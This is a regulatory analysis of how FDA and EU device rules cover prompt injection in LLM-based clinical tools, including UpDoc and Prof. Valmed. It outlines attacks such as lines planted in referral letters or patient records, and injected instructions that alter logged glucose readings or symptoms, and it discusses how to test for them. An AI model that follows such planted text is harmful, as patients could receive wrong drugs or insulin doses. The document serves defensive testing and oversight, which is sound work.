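The FDA describes four groups of tests. The first shows that the manufacturer implemented each security requirement. The second shows that its controls work against the threats in its threat model. The third, vulnerability testing, includes misuse cases, malformed and unexpected inputs, combinations of several weaknesses, and scans of the code for known flaws and built-in passwords. The fourth is penetration testing, in which people try to break in. The report should state the testers' independence and expertise, along with the scope, duration, methods and results of the testing.

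Fuzz testing, which belongs to the vulnerability group, feeds a device large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs and checks that it handles them properly. For the example tool, a fuzzing program might corrupt the internal structure of a PDF or supply a 10,000-page letter, then check for crashes. This is worth doing because the software that extracts text can have ordinary bugs. But it would probably miss the anticoagulant attack, because that letter is a valid file containing a short, grammatical sentence, and the tool responds with a fluent summary and no error.

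Catching a line planted in a letter requires a test with a known right answer, such as comparing the tool's output with a pharmacist's medication list. The FDA's wording does not exclude such a test. A planted line is both an unexpected input and a misuse case, so a good submission would present the test under both headings, with the number of letters tested, the pass mark and the failures.

Penetration testers are more likely to find the problem, provided their assignment includes it. Testers who spend two weeks on logins, encryption and the connection to the record system can write a thorough report without sending the tool a letter. Duke's security review of Scout tested for leaks and overtly harmful content, a reasonable scope that did not include this problem. The FDA recommends that the report state its scope, so an attentive reviewer could notice such an omission.

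For a good file, the manufacturer would give the testers the tool with its defences on and off and let them revise their letters after seeing the output. The file would also include the testers' original report, as the FDA recommends for any outside tester. The agency sets no minimum number of attempts, no minimum duration and no maximum success rate. It recommends further testing after release at intervals that match the risk, such as once a year, which is a long interval for attacks whose success rates can change within weeks.

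### Weaknesses that remain

The FDA writes that no device can be completely secure, so a submission should list the software defects that the manufacturer has left in place and assess their effect on security. The agency explains that a defect acceptable to a software engineer may not be acceptable in a security assessment, because it might appear rarely in ordinary use, but an attacker can look for the conditions that trigger it and produce them every time. The example tool's failure on scans with a table in the footer would be such a defect.

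If a manufacturer plans to correct a weakness later, the FDA recommends that it identify the release that will contain the fix, the release date, and how long the release will take to reach users. No such release exists for prompt injection. The agency describes the patches that the statute requires as actions that modify device code, but no line of code in the example tool tells the model to follow instructions in letters. Retraining the model or adding a filter may lower the success rate of injection but does not remove the weakness.

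The FDA also recommends reporting the percentage of identified vulnerabilities that the manufacturer has patched, but it is unclear what the maker of the example tool should count. Counting each successful letter as a vulnerability could add hundreds in an afternoon of testing, while counting injection as a single vulnerability would keep the percentage patched at zero. A clearer file would leave injection out of that figure, describe it as a permanent weakness, and report the measured success rate for each route, the controls that limit the damage, and the remaining risk.

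Some of that risk passes to the clinician who approves the changes. The FDA accepts such transfers only when the manufacturer knows the relevant risks and has communicated them properly, and it recommends including the transferred tasks in usability tests. For the example tool, clinicians would work through a realistic pile of letters, some with planted lines, and the manufacturer would count how many false proposals they approve. Testing these tasks is probably the guidance's most valuable recommendation for this kind of product, because physicians in the experiment by Hauke and colleagues flagged almost none of the summaries with missing diagnoses.

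The labelling has to tell users what they need to do. The FDA's suggestions include recommended security settings, the SBOM, a description of how the device responds to suspicious events, and instructions for logs and updates. The label for the example tool should also say that letters can contain text invisible on the page, that the summary and the proposal come from the same model and so cannot confirm each other, and that the clinician must open the letter before stopping certain drugs. Warnings such as "Always check the original" are easy for a manufacturer to add but are weak protection by themselves, because a busy clinic may be unable to follow them.

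### The AI draft and the AAMI documents

In January 2025 the FDA issued a separate draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, with a section on cybersecurity. It gives seven examples of AI risks that attackers can affect:

| Risk | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Insert false or altered data |
| Model inversion or stealing | Use forged data to infer details of the model or copy it |
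| Model evasion | Craft inputs that lead the model to a wrong classification |
| Data leakage | Get at sensitive data used in training or operation |
| Overfitting | Make the model adapt badly to altered patient data |
| Model bias | Introduce or worsen biases |
| Performance drift | Shift the input data so that accuracy declines |

The FDA's list of AI threats, which the agency describes as incomplete, does not include prompt injection. Model evasion is the closest entry, since the attacker alters an input to deceive the model. But the FDA describes it in terms of classification, and a tool that writes a false summary has not misclassified anything. The suggested controls are adversarial training (training on attacks), which foundation model developers already do, and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns, which free text doesn't have. Timing partly explains the omission. King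 & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) notes that the FDA had not yet authorised any device with generative AI. The agency has since cleared UpDoc.

On testing, the draft goes further than the general guidance by recommending that the sponsor explain how its security tests suit the risks associated with the model. Those tests should include at least fuzz and penetration testing. The draft also recommends an architecture view that covers the AI. A sponsor could meet the testing minimum by feeding the device corrupted files and attacking its login page, but it would still need to explain why those tests suit a model that reads letters from unknown senders.

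The draft's section on clinical performance is much more demanding. It recommends success criteria fixed in advance, a justified sample size, confidence intervals, test data that the developers cannot see and, for some devices, a comparison of clinicians working with and without the tool. These are most of the elements of a sound injection test, but they apply to how well the device performs its intended use, and the cybersecurity section does not repeat them. A good file for the example tool would include hostile letters in its performance study and apply the stricter rules to them. The manufacturer has a fair argument for this, because receiving letters from outsiders is the tool's intended use.

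The FDA has not yet finalised the draft. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the draft on the B-list, for documents the agency would finish if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising it and drafting advice on generative AI had become top priorities for the following twelve months. The draft still refers manufacturers to the 2023 version of the general cybersecurity guidance, which the agency has since replaced twice.

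Two documents from AAMI, an American standards body for medical technology, fill part of the gap. In the draft, the FDA recommends CR34971, which applies ISO 14971, the international standard for managing safety risks in devices, to AI and machine learning. CR515, from 2025, covers cybersecurity considerations unique to devices with machine learning. The two correspond respectively to the separate safety and security assessments in the general guidance. For the example tool, the safety assessment covers a summary that omits a real change of drug, and both assessments cover a summary altered by a planted line.

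Both documents are voluntary, but they may influence what reviewers ask. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports that since the draft appeared and the FDA recognised CR515, the law firm has seen a dramatic increase in cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including some that never connect to the internet. Its examples cover data management, data poisoning and access to personal data but not prompt injection, though a few examples from one firm can't show what reviewers leave out.

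### Do the existing rules already cover injection?

Device makers have an interest in arguing that the FDA's existing guidance already covers prompt injection. McCarty (2025) reported in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two major trade associations considered the agency's AI draft at least partly redundant with existing guidance. They have a good case on injection, given how the guidance is worded. The FDA defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its controls, its implementation or human behaviour that somebody could exploit, and a model that follows instructions in a letter easily fits that definition. The agency expects manufacturers to treat known vulnerabilities as foreseeable risks, test unexpected inputs and show that controls work, and the statute lets it demand the information it needs.

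General wording also stays useful longer than a list. Clusmann and colleagues published the first version of their prompt injection attacks using cancer images in 2024, and the FDA's list of AI risks still omitted prompt injection months later. A manufacturer that worked only from the list would have missed the risk, but one that asked how an outsider could make the product harm a patient would have had a fair chance of finding it.

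The weak point is that the manufacturer writes the threat model, and much of the testing follows from it. Suppose the maker of the example tool lists attackers on the network, stolen passwords and malicious updates, but not letters with planted instructions. The guidance then recommends evidence of controls against the threats on that list. The manufacturer runs fuzz tests with corrupted files and hires testers to attack the login and the record connection. It submits every recommended part of the file, including a complete SBOM, four architecture views, a plan for handling later vulnerabilities and a clear label, although nobody has tested the tool with a letter containing planted instructions.

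A reviewer who knows about prompt injection can still ask for an injection test, and the rules support the request, but this protection depends on the reviewer noticing that the test is missing. The 510(k) route may make this harder over time. The FDA looks for risks that are new compared with an older device, so if that device is an LLM-based tool that was never tested for injection, the same weakness in the next tool won't count as new.

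Outsiders can't easily check how often this happens, because security files are confidential. Even the public summary the FDA recommends in its AI draft covers the type of model, the data and the plans for updates, but not security test results.

The FDA still treats the matter as open. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency's August discussion paper (FDA, 2026) as an effort to evaluate whether existing approaches are sufficient for such devices. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October, American and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI.

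The existing rules are broad enough to cover prompt injection but do not ensure that anyone tests for it. The FDA could close most of this gap with a small addition to its recommendations. It already recommends that manufacturers assume an adversary controls the hospital network. If it also recommended assuming that an adversary can write any outside text the model reads, every such tool's threat model would include letters containing injected instructions, and the recommended tests of controls would have to cover them.

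## UpDoc: the first cleared device with a patient-facing language model

The UpDoc app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Its maker, also called UpDoc, submitted it to the FDA on 29 September 2025, and the agency cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December, under the number K253281. The company announced the clearance on 25 June 2026 and described the app as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing LLMs.

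Two public documents explain the decision. The FDA (2025) released its clearance letter with a summary the company prepared. The agency's reviewers wrote a shorter account, the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*.

### What the FDA cleared

UpDoc is available only by prescription and is not for type 1 diabetes. Through a web portal, a clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose and the target range for blood glucose. The clinician also specifies what should happen if the patient's glucose is too low or too high. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, either by typing them into the app or by telling a conversational agent by voice or chat. A connected meter can also send the readings directly. The software calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan.

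The older device used for comparison was d-Nav, made by Hygieia, which also calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes but takes its data from a keypad or a linked meter. UpDoc's maker argued, and the FDA agreed, that the two devices have the same intended use and that voice and chat are additional ways of entering data. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, a category under an old regulation for lung-function calculators.

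The cloud software has two parts, a Conversation Service (the "UpDoc Agent") and a Clinical Service. Neither document explicitly states which part calculates the dose. It is probably the Clinical Service, judging by the names and by the FDA's requirement that the dosing logic remain deterministic, meaning that ordinary program code gives the same dose for the same inputs. An LLM that writes varied replies would not meet that requirement.

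The company lists software, cybersecurity and human-factors testing, but no clinical testing. The FDA found that clinicians, and patients with varying experience of technology and diabetes, could safely carry out the device's critical tasks in the human-factors studies. The agency held the software documentation to the standard for a "major level of concern" because a wrong insulin dose can injure a patient. Its only comment on security was that the documentation covered considerations appropriate to the device's connectivity and data handling. Neither document names a language model, mentions prompt injection or reports how often the agent records something incorrectly.

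### What the company and commentators add

The claims that UpDoc uses LLMs and that it is the first such device cleared both come from the company, and outsiders can't easily check the second. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026) reports that the FDA has said only that it will explore ways to tag devices built on foundation models. The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека* reports, citing the Associated Press, that the agency says it has not authorised any AI chatbot. The agency's statement is compatible with the company's claim if the FDA regards UpDoc as a dose calculator with a conversational interface.

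The announcement probably concerned K253281, although this was not clear at first. On the day it appeared, the consultancy Innolitics thought it might refer to a newer clearance that the FDA had not yet published (*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). Two law firms connect it to the December decision, McGuireWoods in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*.

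Nobody outside the company and the FDA knows which model the cleared version runs on. Fox reported in *UpDoc to develop conversational, assistant-directed AI providers* that the product used GPT-4 and Google models when the company launched in early 2024, almost two years before the clearance. One of the company's patents describes an LLM that follows an agenda and fills in set fields, such as a glucose reading, while a separate algorithm checks thresholds and decides on dose changes. Innolitics infers that the cleared device works the same way, but acknowledges that a patent doesn't prove what a product contains.

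The FDA clearance covers insulin instructions, but the company also describes a broader product. In its June announcement, UpDoc (2026) lists medication adjustments, help with lab orders and coordination with care teams. In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, chief executive Sharif Vakili gives starting and stopping a medication as examples of what clinical AI can do. He also says that physicians are still double-checking the system and that the agent can't go beyond what the physician has authorised for each patient, which matches the FDA's description.

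Vakili cites a randomised trial at Stanford in which 81% of patients managed by a voice system brought their blood sugar under control within two months, compared with about 25% under usual care. But he says the trial used an earlier research system, not UpDoc itself. The trial supports the general approach but is not evidence of how accurately UpDoc's language model records what patients say.

### A false reading

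Most of the text that UpDoc's agent receives comes from the patient, who has little reason to attack her own treatment. Someone else with access to her phone is a more plausible attacker. Mistakes are even more plausible, since the agent might mishear a number or pick up another voice in the room. A deliberate injection and a mistake can put the same false entry in the record, so their consequences can be analyzed together.

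If the two services are separate, as the evidence suggests, a message cannot rewrite the dosing rule, but it can change the numbers the rule uses. Suppose a patient takes 20 units of long-acting insulin a day, and her plan aims for glucose of 80 to 130 mg/dL, the range the company gives as an example. She says "one fifteen" and the agent records 150. Her glucose is within the target range, but the rule receives a high reading and may recommend more insulin.

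By default, UpDoc limits each change to 20% of the current dose, though a clinician can set a different limit. After k increases in a row, the highest possible dose is

the smaller of 20 × 1.2ᵏ and the clinician's maximum

Five successive increases could raise the dose to at most 24, 28.8, 34.6, 41.5 and 49.8 units. The last dose is about two and a half times what the patient needs and could cause dangerously low blood sugar. If the clinician had set a maximum of 40 units, the fourth increase would stop there.

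The clinician also sets a minimum interval between increases, from 3 to 10 days depending on the insulin, so the first and fifth increases would be at least 12 to 40 days apart. UpDoc can allow faster increases than d-Nav, which limits them to one a week and would need at least 28 days between the first and fifth.

One false reading probably would not start this sequence. The FDA's description of planned changes refers to the number of glucose readings used to calculate an average, so UpDoc apparently averages several. If a plan used three readings and the other two were 110, the third would have to exceed 170 to push the average above 130, so mishearing 115 as 150 once would not raise it enough.

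Averaging doesn't help if the error repeats. The agent might consistently misunderstand one patient's accent, or a planted instruction might remain in the conversation history and affect every later entry. Even then, the extra insulin would lower the patient's real glucose, so the false entries would have to replace lower and lower readings. A connected meter would make false entries harder to introduce, because its readings presumably reach the dosing code without passing through the conversation.

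Wrong decreases can accumulate faster than wrong increases because UpDoc allows a decrease every day. Five daily cuts of 20% would take the dose from 20 units to about 6.6 and leave the patient's diabetes poorly treated. Repeated decreases trigger a clinician review, but the public documents don't give the number required.

### Symptoms and spoken instructions

The 20% limit does not protect against a missing symptom. If a patient reports a symptom that her plan covers, UpDoc may change the dose, or it may lock and tell her to seek medical attention. If the plan does not cover the symptom, UpDoc always locks. This is a cautious design that d-Nav lacks, but it works only if the symptom reaches the dosing code.

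The company says that UpDoc does not interpret symptoms and only lets patients log whether they have any. That is straightforward with a tick box, but in a conversation a patient may say that she felt a bit odd in the night and had some juice, and the software has to decide whether that counts as a symptom. If an injected instruction or a misunderstanding leads the agent to record "no symptoms", the lock does not engage. The worst case combines a false high reading that calls for more insulin with a missed sign of low blood sugar that should have blocked the increase.

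The agent also passes the calculated dose back to the patient. If ordinary code inserts the number into the reply, the model can't alter it. If the model writes the whole sentence, it could write 42 units when the Clinical Service had calculated 24, and a 20% limit applied during the calculation would not catch the mistake. The public documents don't make clear which method UpDoc uses. The app keeps a record of the current insulin instructions, so a careful patient could check the reply against it.

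Innolitics takes a similar view of the risk, arguing that with a fixed dosing engine, the main question is whether the model extracts the right facts and sends them to the right place. The spoken reply deserves the same attention because it is the last step before the patient injects.

### Changes the company can make without a new submission

Along with the device, the FDA authorised a list of planned changes, called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The agency's decision summary says there are six categories of change but lists only five, and the company's summary also lists five. The number six may be a mistake, or the published version may leave out a category.

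| Category | Examples | Bearing on false or injected messages |
|---|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | Target range for fasting glucose, number of readings in an average, maximum configurable dose, symptom definitions | Could tighten or loosen the limits on a false entry |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, updated dosing ranges | Slight, unless a range becomes wider |
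| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, corrections before meals, sliding scales | More of what the patient says about meals would affect the dose |
| Interface | Instructions in Spanish or Mandarin, new layouts | Patients might misread instructions in a new translation |
| Data input | Apple HealthKit, new glucose monitors, external logs, voice commands | Adds routes by which outside data can enter |

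Every change must pass all of its automated tests and leave the deterministic dosing logic intact. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. IntuitionLabs concludes that the company can't use the plan to give the model more control over doses, which seems right. But the first category includes some of the values that limit the damage from a false entry. For example, the company could raise the maximum configurable dose under the plan, and clinicians could then set higher dose limits for their patients.

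None of the five published categories mentions replacing the language model, so replacement appears to fall outside the plan. The company could argue that a new model is an alternative way of entering data, but the examples in that category are new sources and channels, and a different model behind the same chat window is neither.

For changes outside the plan, the company first decides for itself whether it needs another FDA submission. The clearance letter requires one if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new model that misheard numbers or missed symptoms more often would meet that test, but the company would have to measure both error rates to find out. The exact-match rule for imported data would be a good standard for this comparison if the company also applied it to conversations.

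### Narrow design and missing test results

The law firm Steptoe attributes UpDoc's clearance to its narrow design, which keeps the language model away from clinical decisions. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that another firm, Nixon Law Group, thinks separating the conversation from the clinical engine makes a product easier to validate. This argument holds for the dose calculation, because reviewers can test that code with every combination of inputs near a threshold.

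Outsiders can't tell whether anyone tested the conversation with hostile messages. The company says it tested cybersecurity according to the FDA's guidance, but that guidance doesn't mention prompt injection, so the statement would be true whether its testers had run thousands of injected conversations or none. The confidential file may contain good results, and the FDA's reviewers may have asked for them.

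The narrow design makes this gap less serious for glucose readings, where the limits, the averaging and the patient's own meter all reduce the harm from an error. It helps much less with symptoms and spoken doses. Publishing the missing figures would also take fairly little work, because ordinary code could score the conversations, just as it could score the example tool's medication lists. A tester could script a patient who reports a reading of 115 and shakiness, add an instruction to ignore the shakiness, and compare the record and the spoken dose with the script. As with the test letters, 2,995 varied, independent conversations without an error would support an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate. The company could publish that result without revealing any attack text.

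Steptoe expects companies to hand the model a little more of the decision with each new submission. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, had selected it to lead the development of an autonomous clinical AI system. A 20% limit makes sense for adjusting a dose, but starting or stopping a drug can't be limited to a small step in the same way. A product that started or stopped drugs based on a conversation would need some other check, such as a clinician who speaks to the patient first.

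## Europe: conformity assessment and the Prof. Valmed certificate

Prof. Valmed, a chatbot for doctors, received its European certificate more than eight months before the FDA cleared UpDoc. Made by a start-up of the same name in Langen, Germany, it answers questions about diagnosis and treatment in any specialty. VDE, a German technology organisation that advised the company, described it in the April 2025 release *Medical co-pilot* as the first AI-supported tool for clinical decision support that a notified body had certified in class IIb. That is the second highest of Europe's four main device classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* lists ventilators and infusion pumps as typical class IIb devices.

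The assessment by MDC, a German notified body, took 18 months and thousands of pages of documents, according to *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device*, the consultancy Hardian Health's account of a webinar with the founders. Chief executive Vera Roedel said the company had to convince MDC that its approach made sense, because nobody had taken a product of this kind through the procedure before. Other AI products have since reached the same class. In September 2026, *Qure.ai's Clinical Decision Support System Aira Among World's First* (2026) announced a class IIb certificate for a primary care system that combines decision support with documentation and workflow automation.

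### What the closed library keeps out

When a doctor types a question, Prof. Valmed searches about 2.5 million documents that the company has selected, such as guidelines, handbooks and regulatory texts. An LLM, which Hardian Health identifies as GPT 4.0, then uses the retrieved passages to write an answer with references. Co-founder Heinz Wiendl said the product relies on the model to converse and combine material, and on the selection of documents for quality.

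This design makes injection through retrieved documents much harder, because the tool doesn't search the open web, where an attacker could plant a counterfeit guideline. The library doesn't protect against injections in other text that enters the prompt.

| Text the model reads | Who can write it | Effect of the closed library |
|---|---|---|
| Selected guidelines and handbooks | Their publishers | Strong, since a fake has to get past the company's selection |
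| Articles from PubMed and Cochrane, two research databases the company has connected | Authors whose work the databases list | Partial, since journals and editors check the work but not for hidden instructions |
| The doctor's question | The doctor, who may paste in part of a letter | None |
| The patient's record | Other clinics, laboratories, and anyone whose letter a clinic has filed | None |

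The last row may describe a recent change. VDE's announcement describes only typed questions and prompts. By August 2026, Prof. Valmed was also drawing on patient records, according to T-Systems' *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment* (2026), a release from the company's sales partner. In that release, Roedel says that medical history, patient records and clinical context enter every analysis, and the product can run inside hospital systems and practice software. Neither release makes clear whether MDC assessed a version that read records.

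The references that T-Systems presents as a safeguard help doctors check medical claims, but not facts about the patient. Suppose someone hides a line in an outside letter falsely stating that a patient's kidneys work normally. Prof. Valmed might then recommend the standard dose of a drug that the kidneys clear and accurately cite the correct guideline. A doctor who checks the guideline will find that it supports the answer, and nothing in a medical library could show that the statement about the patient's kidneys is false.

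### What is public about the testing

Hardian Health describes three phases of clinical evaluation. In the first, the tool answered hundreds of questions several times each to check that its answers were consistent. The second compared it with board-certified specialists, and the third tested it with medical professionals from different backgrounds. The tests covered around 900 questions and produced a "safety index" of 0.26, which Hardian Health takes to mean a very low risk of harm. The number is hard to interpret because Hardian Health doesn't give the scale.

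Even if none of 900 independent questions had led to a dangerous answer, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers would be about 3/900, or 0.33%, and that limit would apply only to questions like those in the test. The consistency phase does not help against injection, since Güler and colleagues found that attacked models repeat the same wrong answer almost every time.

VDE states that rigorous testing ensured the product's security, but gives no results. VDE, Hardian Health and T-Systems do not mention any test with hostile text in their accounts. T-Systems also lists three certificates, including ISO 27001, for the data centres where the partners plan to host the product, but these cover only the operator and its buildings.

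The confidential file may contain much more. European law requires manufacturers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices. Prof. Valmed is in neither category, so less information about it is public than about a hip implant.

### Classification under Rule 11

MDC applied the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. The manufacturer first classifies its own product. Under Rule 11, which covers software, the class of a product that informs diagnosis or treatment depends on how much harm a decision based on it could cause.

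| What a decision based on the software may cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| A serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less severe | IIa |

The rule also places software that monitors the body in class IIa or IIb, and all remaining software in class I.

Read literally, the first row could be very broad. Doctors can ask Prof. Valmed about any disease, and some diseases kill quickly. iatroX's *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark* reports that the product's instructions for use put it in class IIb, so the company must have persuaded MDC that the tool has a limited role in decisions about such diseases. The maker of the example tool would face the same discussion. Wrongly stopping an anticoagulant can cause a stroke, which points to class III, but the manufacturer would reply that a clinician approves every change.

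### The file, the audit and the certificate

Next, the manufacturer assembles technical documentation that describes the device and its intended purpose, explains the design, records the risk management and shows how the device meets each requirement in Annex I, the regulation's list of safety and performance requirements. For software, the file normally summarises all testing before release, both in-house and in a simulated or real user environment. A test with planted letters would belong there.

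The notified body then audits the manufacturer's quality management system, the set of procedures for design, suppliers, risk control, complaints and corrections. The audit includes a visit to the manufacturer and, where appropriate, to its suppliers. For a product built on GPT-4, the most important supplier is OpenAI, and a notified body is unlikely to audit OpenAI for one small customer. Roedel said the manufacturer openly treats the model as "software of unknown provenance". Device engineers use that term for a component that was not developed for medical use or whose development records are missing. They control such a component by specifying what it must do and testing whether it does.

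The notified body examines more of the technical documentation for higher-risk classes. In class III, it examines the file of every device. In class IIb, it examines at least one representative device from each group of similar devices, and in class IIa, at least one from each broader category. A class IIb certificate therefore mainly certifies the quality system, backed by a sample of product files. This matters little for a company with a single product, because the sample has to be that product, and the thousands of pages suggest that MDC read Prof. Valmed's file closely. For a large software company with several similar tools, the notified body might examine the tool that summarises laboratory results and not the one that reads outside letters.

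If the assessment succeeds, the notified body issues a certificate for up to five years, and the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The notified body then audits the company at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The manufacturer must collect safety data on the device in use and, for class IIb devices, update a safety report every year. It must also submit significant changes to the device to the notified body.

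### Security requirements in device law

Annex I contains no separate chapter on cybersecurity. Several requirements have to do the work together:

- Software must follow the state of the art in its development life cycle, risk management (including information security), verification and validation.
- Devices must have protection, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them from working as intended.
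- Manufacturers must set out the minimum IT security measures that users need to run the software, including protection against unauthorised access.
- Manufacturers must reduce the risks from harmful interactions between the software and its IT environment.

The wording on unauthorised access fits prompt injection poorly, because someone who adds a line to a referral letter doesn't access the example tool, and the letter arrives through the manufacturer's intended route. The first requirement fits better because it refers to the state of the art. When MDC began its work on Prof. Valmed, a manufacturer might have argued that injection tests were not yet part of the state of the art in medical software. That argument would be difficult to make after the attack studies of 2025 and 2026.

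Another part of Annex I, more useful to a reviewer, requires manufacturers to control risks in a fixed order: first by safe design, then by protective measures such as alarms, and only then by warnings and training. A manufacturer that could leave anticoagulants out of the tool's proposals therefore can't just warn clinicians to check the original letter. It would have to argue that leaving them out isn't feasible, or that patients would lose more than they would gain. American device makers can cite the FDA's guidance on transferred risks, but the European order is binding law.

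The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which the national authorities work together, explained these requirements in MDCG 2019-16, which isn't binding but which notified bodies generally follow. The guidance recommends building in security from the start, using several layers of defence, and dividing responsibility clearly among the manufacturer, the hospital and the installer. For testing, it suggests largely the same methods as the FDA. It also warns that overly strict security can harm patients, for instance when a complicated login delays emergency treatment. A filter that blocks legitimate letters could also cause harm. The guidance dates from 2019, before LLM-based tools reached clinics, and prompt injection isn't among its examples.

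IEC 81001-5-1, an international standard from 2021, sets out how manufacturers of health software should address security throughout a product's life, including planning, requirements, design, coding, testing, release, maintenance and the handling of reported flaws. Manufacturers must test that the security requirements have been implemented and that the controls work against the threats in the threat model. They must also look for vulnerabilities, try to break in, and manage conflicts of interest between testers and developers. The last requirement is useful when a start-up's own engineers write the letters used to test for prompt injection.

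An auditor can check whether the manufacturer followed each of these steps, but the manufacturer also writes the threat model, a weakness the standard shares with the FDA's guidance.

### What Article 15 of the AI Act adds

The AI Act, Europe's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closer to covering prompt injection explicitly. It imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI device that needs a notified body is automatically high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control manipulation of training data or pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality,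 model flaws, and inputs designed to make the model err.

Article 15 doesn't use the term "prompt injection", but a hidden line about an anticoagulant is plainly an input designed to make the model err, and it alters the tool's output. Europe's wording isn't limited to classification, unlike the similar entry in the FDA's draft list, so it also covers false summaries. Another paragraph of the article requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the system's operating environment, which would cover stray text that nobody planted.

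Other articles would turn this into something a reviewer can check.

| AI Act | Duty | What it would mean for the example tool |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Test before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance | A limit on dangerous proposals for each route, with enough letters to support it |
| Article 13 | State in the instructions for use the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that tests have shown | Clinics could read the measured results before buying |
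| Article 14 | Let the people overseeing the system understand its limits and stay alert to over-reliance | Evidence that clinicians notice planted errors |
| Article 25 | Agree in writing with suppliers on the information and technical access needed for compliance | Test results and access from the maker of the foundation model |

Article 13 of the AI Act could at least give customers the missing information about Prof. Valmed's security testing. Article 25, which requires a written agreement between manufacturers and their suppliers, would help small manufacturers, which have little power to negotiate terms with a foundation model company. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to add "AI model" to the supplies that the agreement must cover. The exemption for free and open-source components doesn't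 extend to general-purpose models.

The Act sets no maximum attack success rate. Article 15 requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the manufacturer sets the thresholds under Article 9. A weak test with a lenient threshold could satisfy the wording if the notified body accepted it.

### One notified body for both laws

A manufacturer doesn't need separate assessments under the medical device rules and the AI Act. In 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group and the European Artificial Intelligence Board issued joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the two laws fit together. A manufacturer can keep one technical file and one quality system that also cover the AI Act's additional requirements, and the notified body examines everything within the device procedure.

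The Digital Omnibus confirms this arrangement. A notified body for medical devices may also assess the AI requirements if the authorities checked its independence and competence in AI when they designated it. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. New codes for types of AI technology will show which kinds of system each body is competent to assess.

The Omnibus also keeps several paragraphs of the AI Act's Annex VII in force for devices. Under one of them, a notified body that isn't satisfied with the provider's tests must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. A body in MDC's position could then write 300 hostile letters and test the device with them. Another paragraph lets the body demand access to the trained model, but only after it has exhausted other reasonable means. OpenAI might refuse access to a model it doesn't sell, which is one more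 reason to settle the terms in writing beforehand. In practice, a lack of qualified staff is more likely to limit this testing. A notified body that has spent decades checking sterilisation and alarms would need people who know how to attack an LLM, and so far its customers have had little reason to pay for them.

### The timetable in December 2026

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, with a later date for products such as devices. In July 2026 the Omnibus set the date for devices at 2 August 2028, on the grounds that standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready.

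| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for guidelines on fitting the AI Act into existing risk and quality systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for acts that may limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices |

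If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the duties begin, it may keep selling that model without additional certification until the design changes significantly. The maker of the example tool could therefore launch in July 2028 and sell it for years without meeting Article 15. Prof. Valmed could benefit in the same way, but software changes often, and a change to the underlying language model might count as a significant design change.

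The lack of a harmonised cybersecurity standard makes this period harder to use well. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. The European standards bodies are drafting such a standard for Article 15, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity for AI systems, but the presumption will begin only once the European Commission cites the finished version in the Official Journal. Until then, a manufacturer and its notified body must agree on what counts as "appropriate" resistance to planted text, much as Prof. Valmed and MDC had to agree on a clinical evaluation.

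Under the Omnibus, high-risk systems that meet the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on connected products, count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Device makers cannot use this shortcut because that law excludes medical devices.

### A second attempt to move devices out of the AI Act

It is now unclear whether Article 15 will ever apply directly to a device like Prof. Valmed. During the Omnibus negotiations, manufacturers pressed for a single set of rules under device law, and the European Parliament proposed an exemption. Negotiators rejected it in the final deal of May 2026. MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption and medical technology had not.

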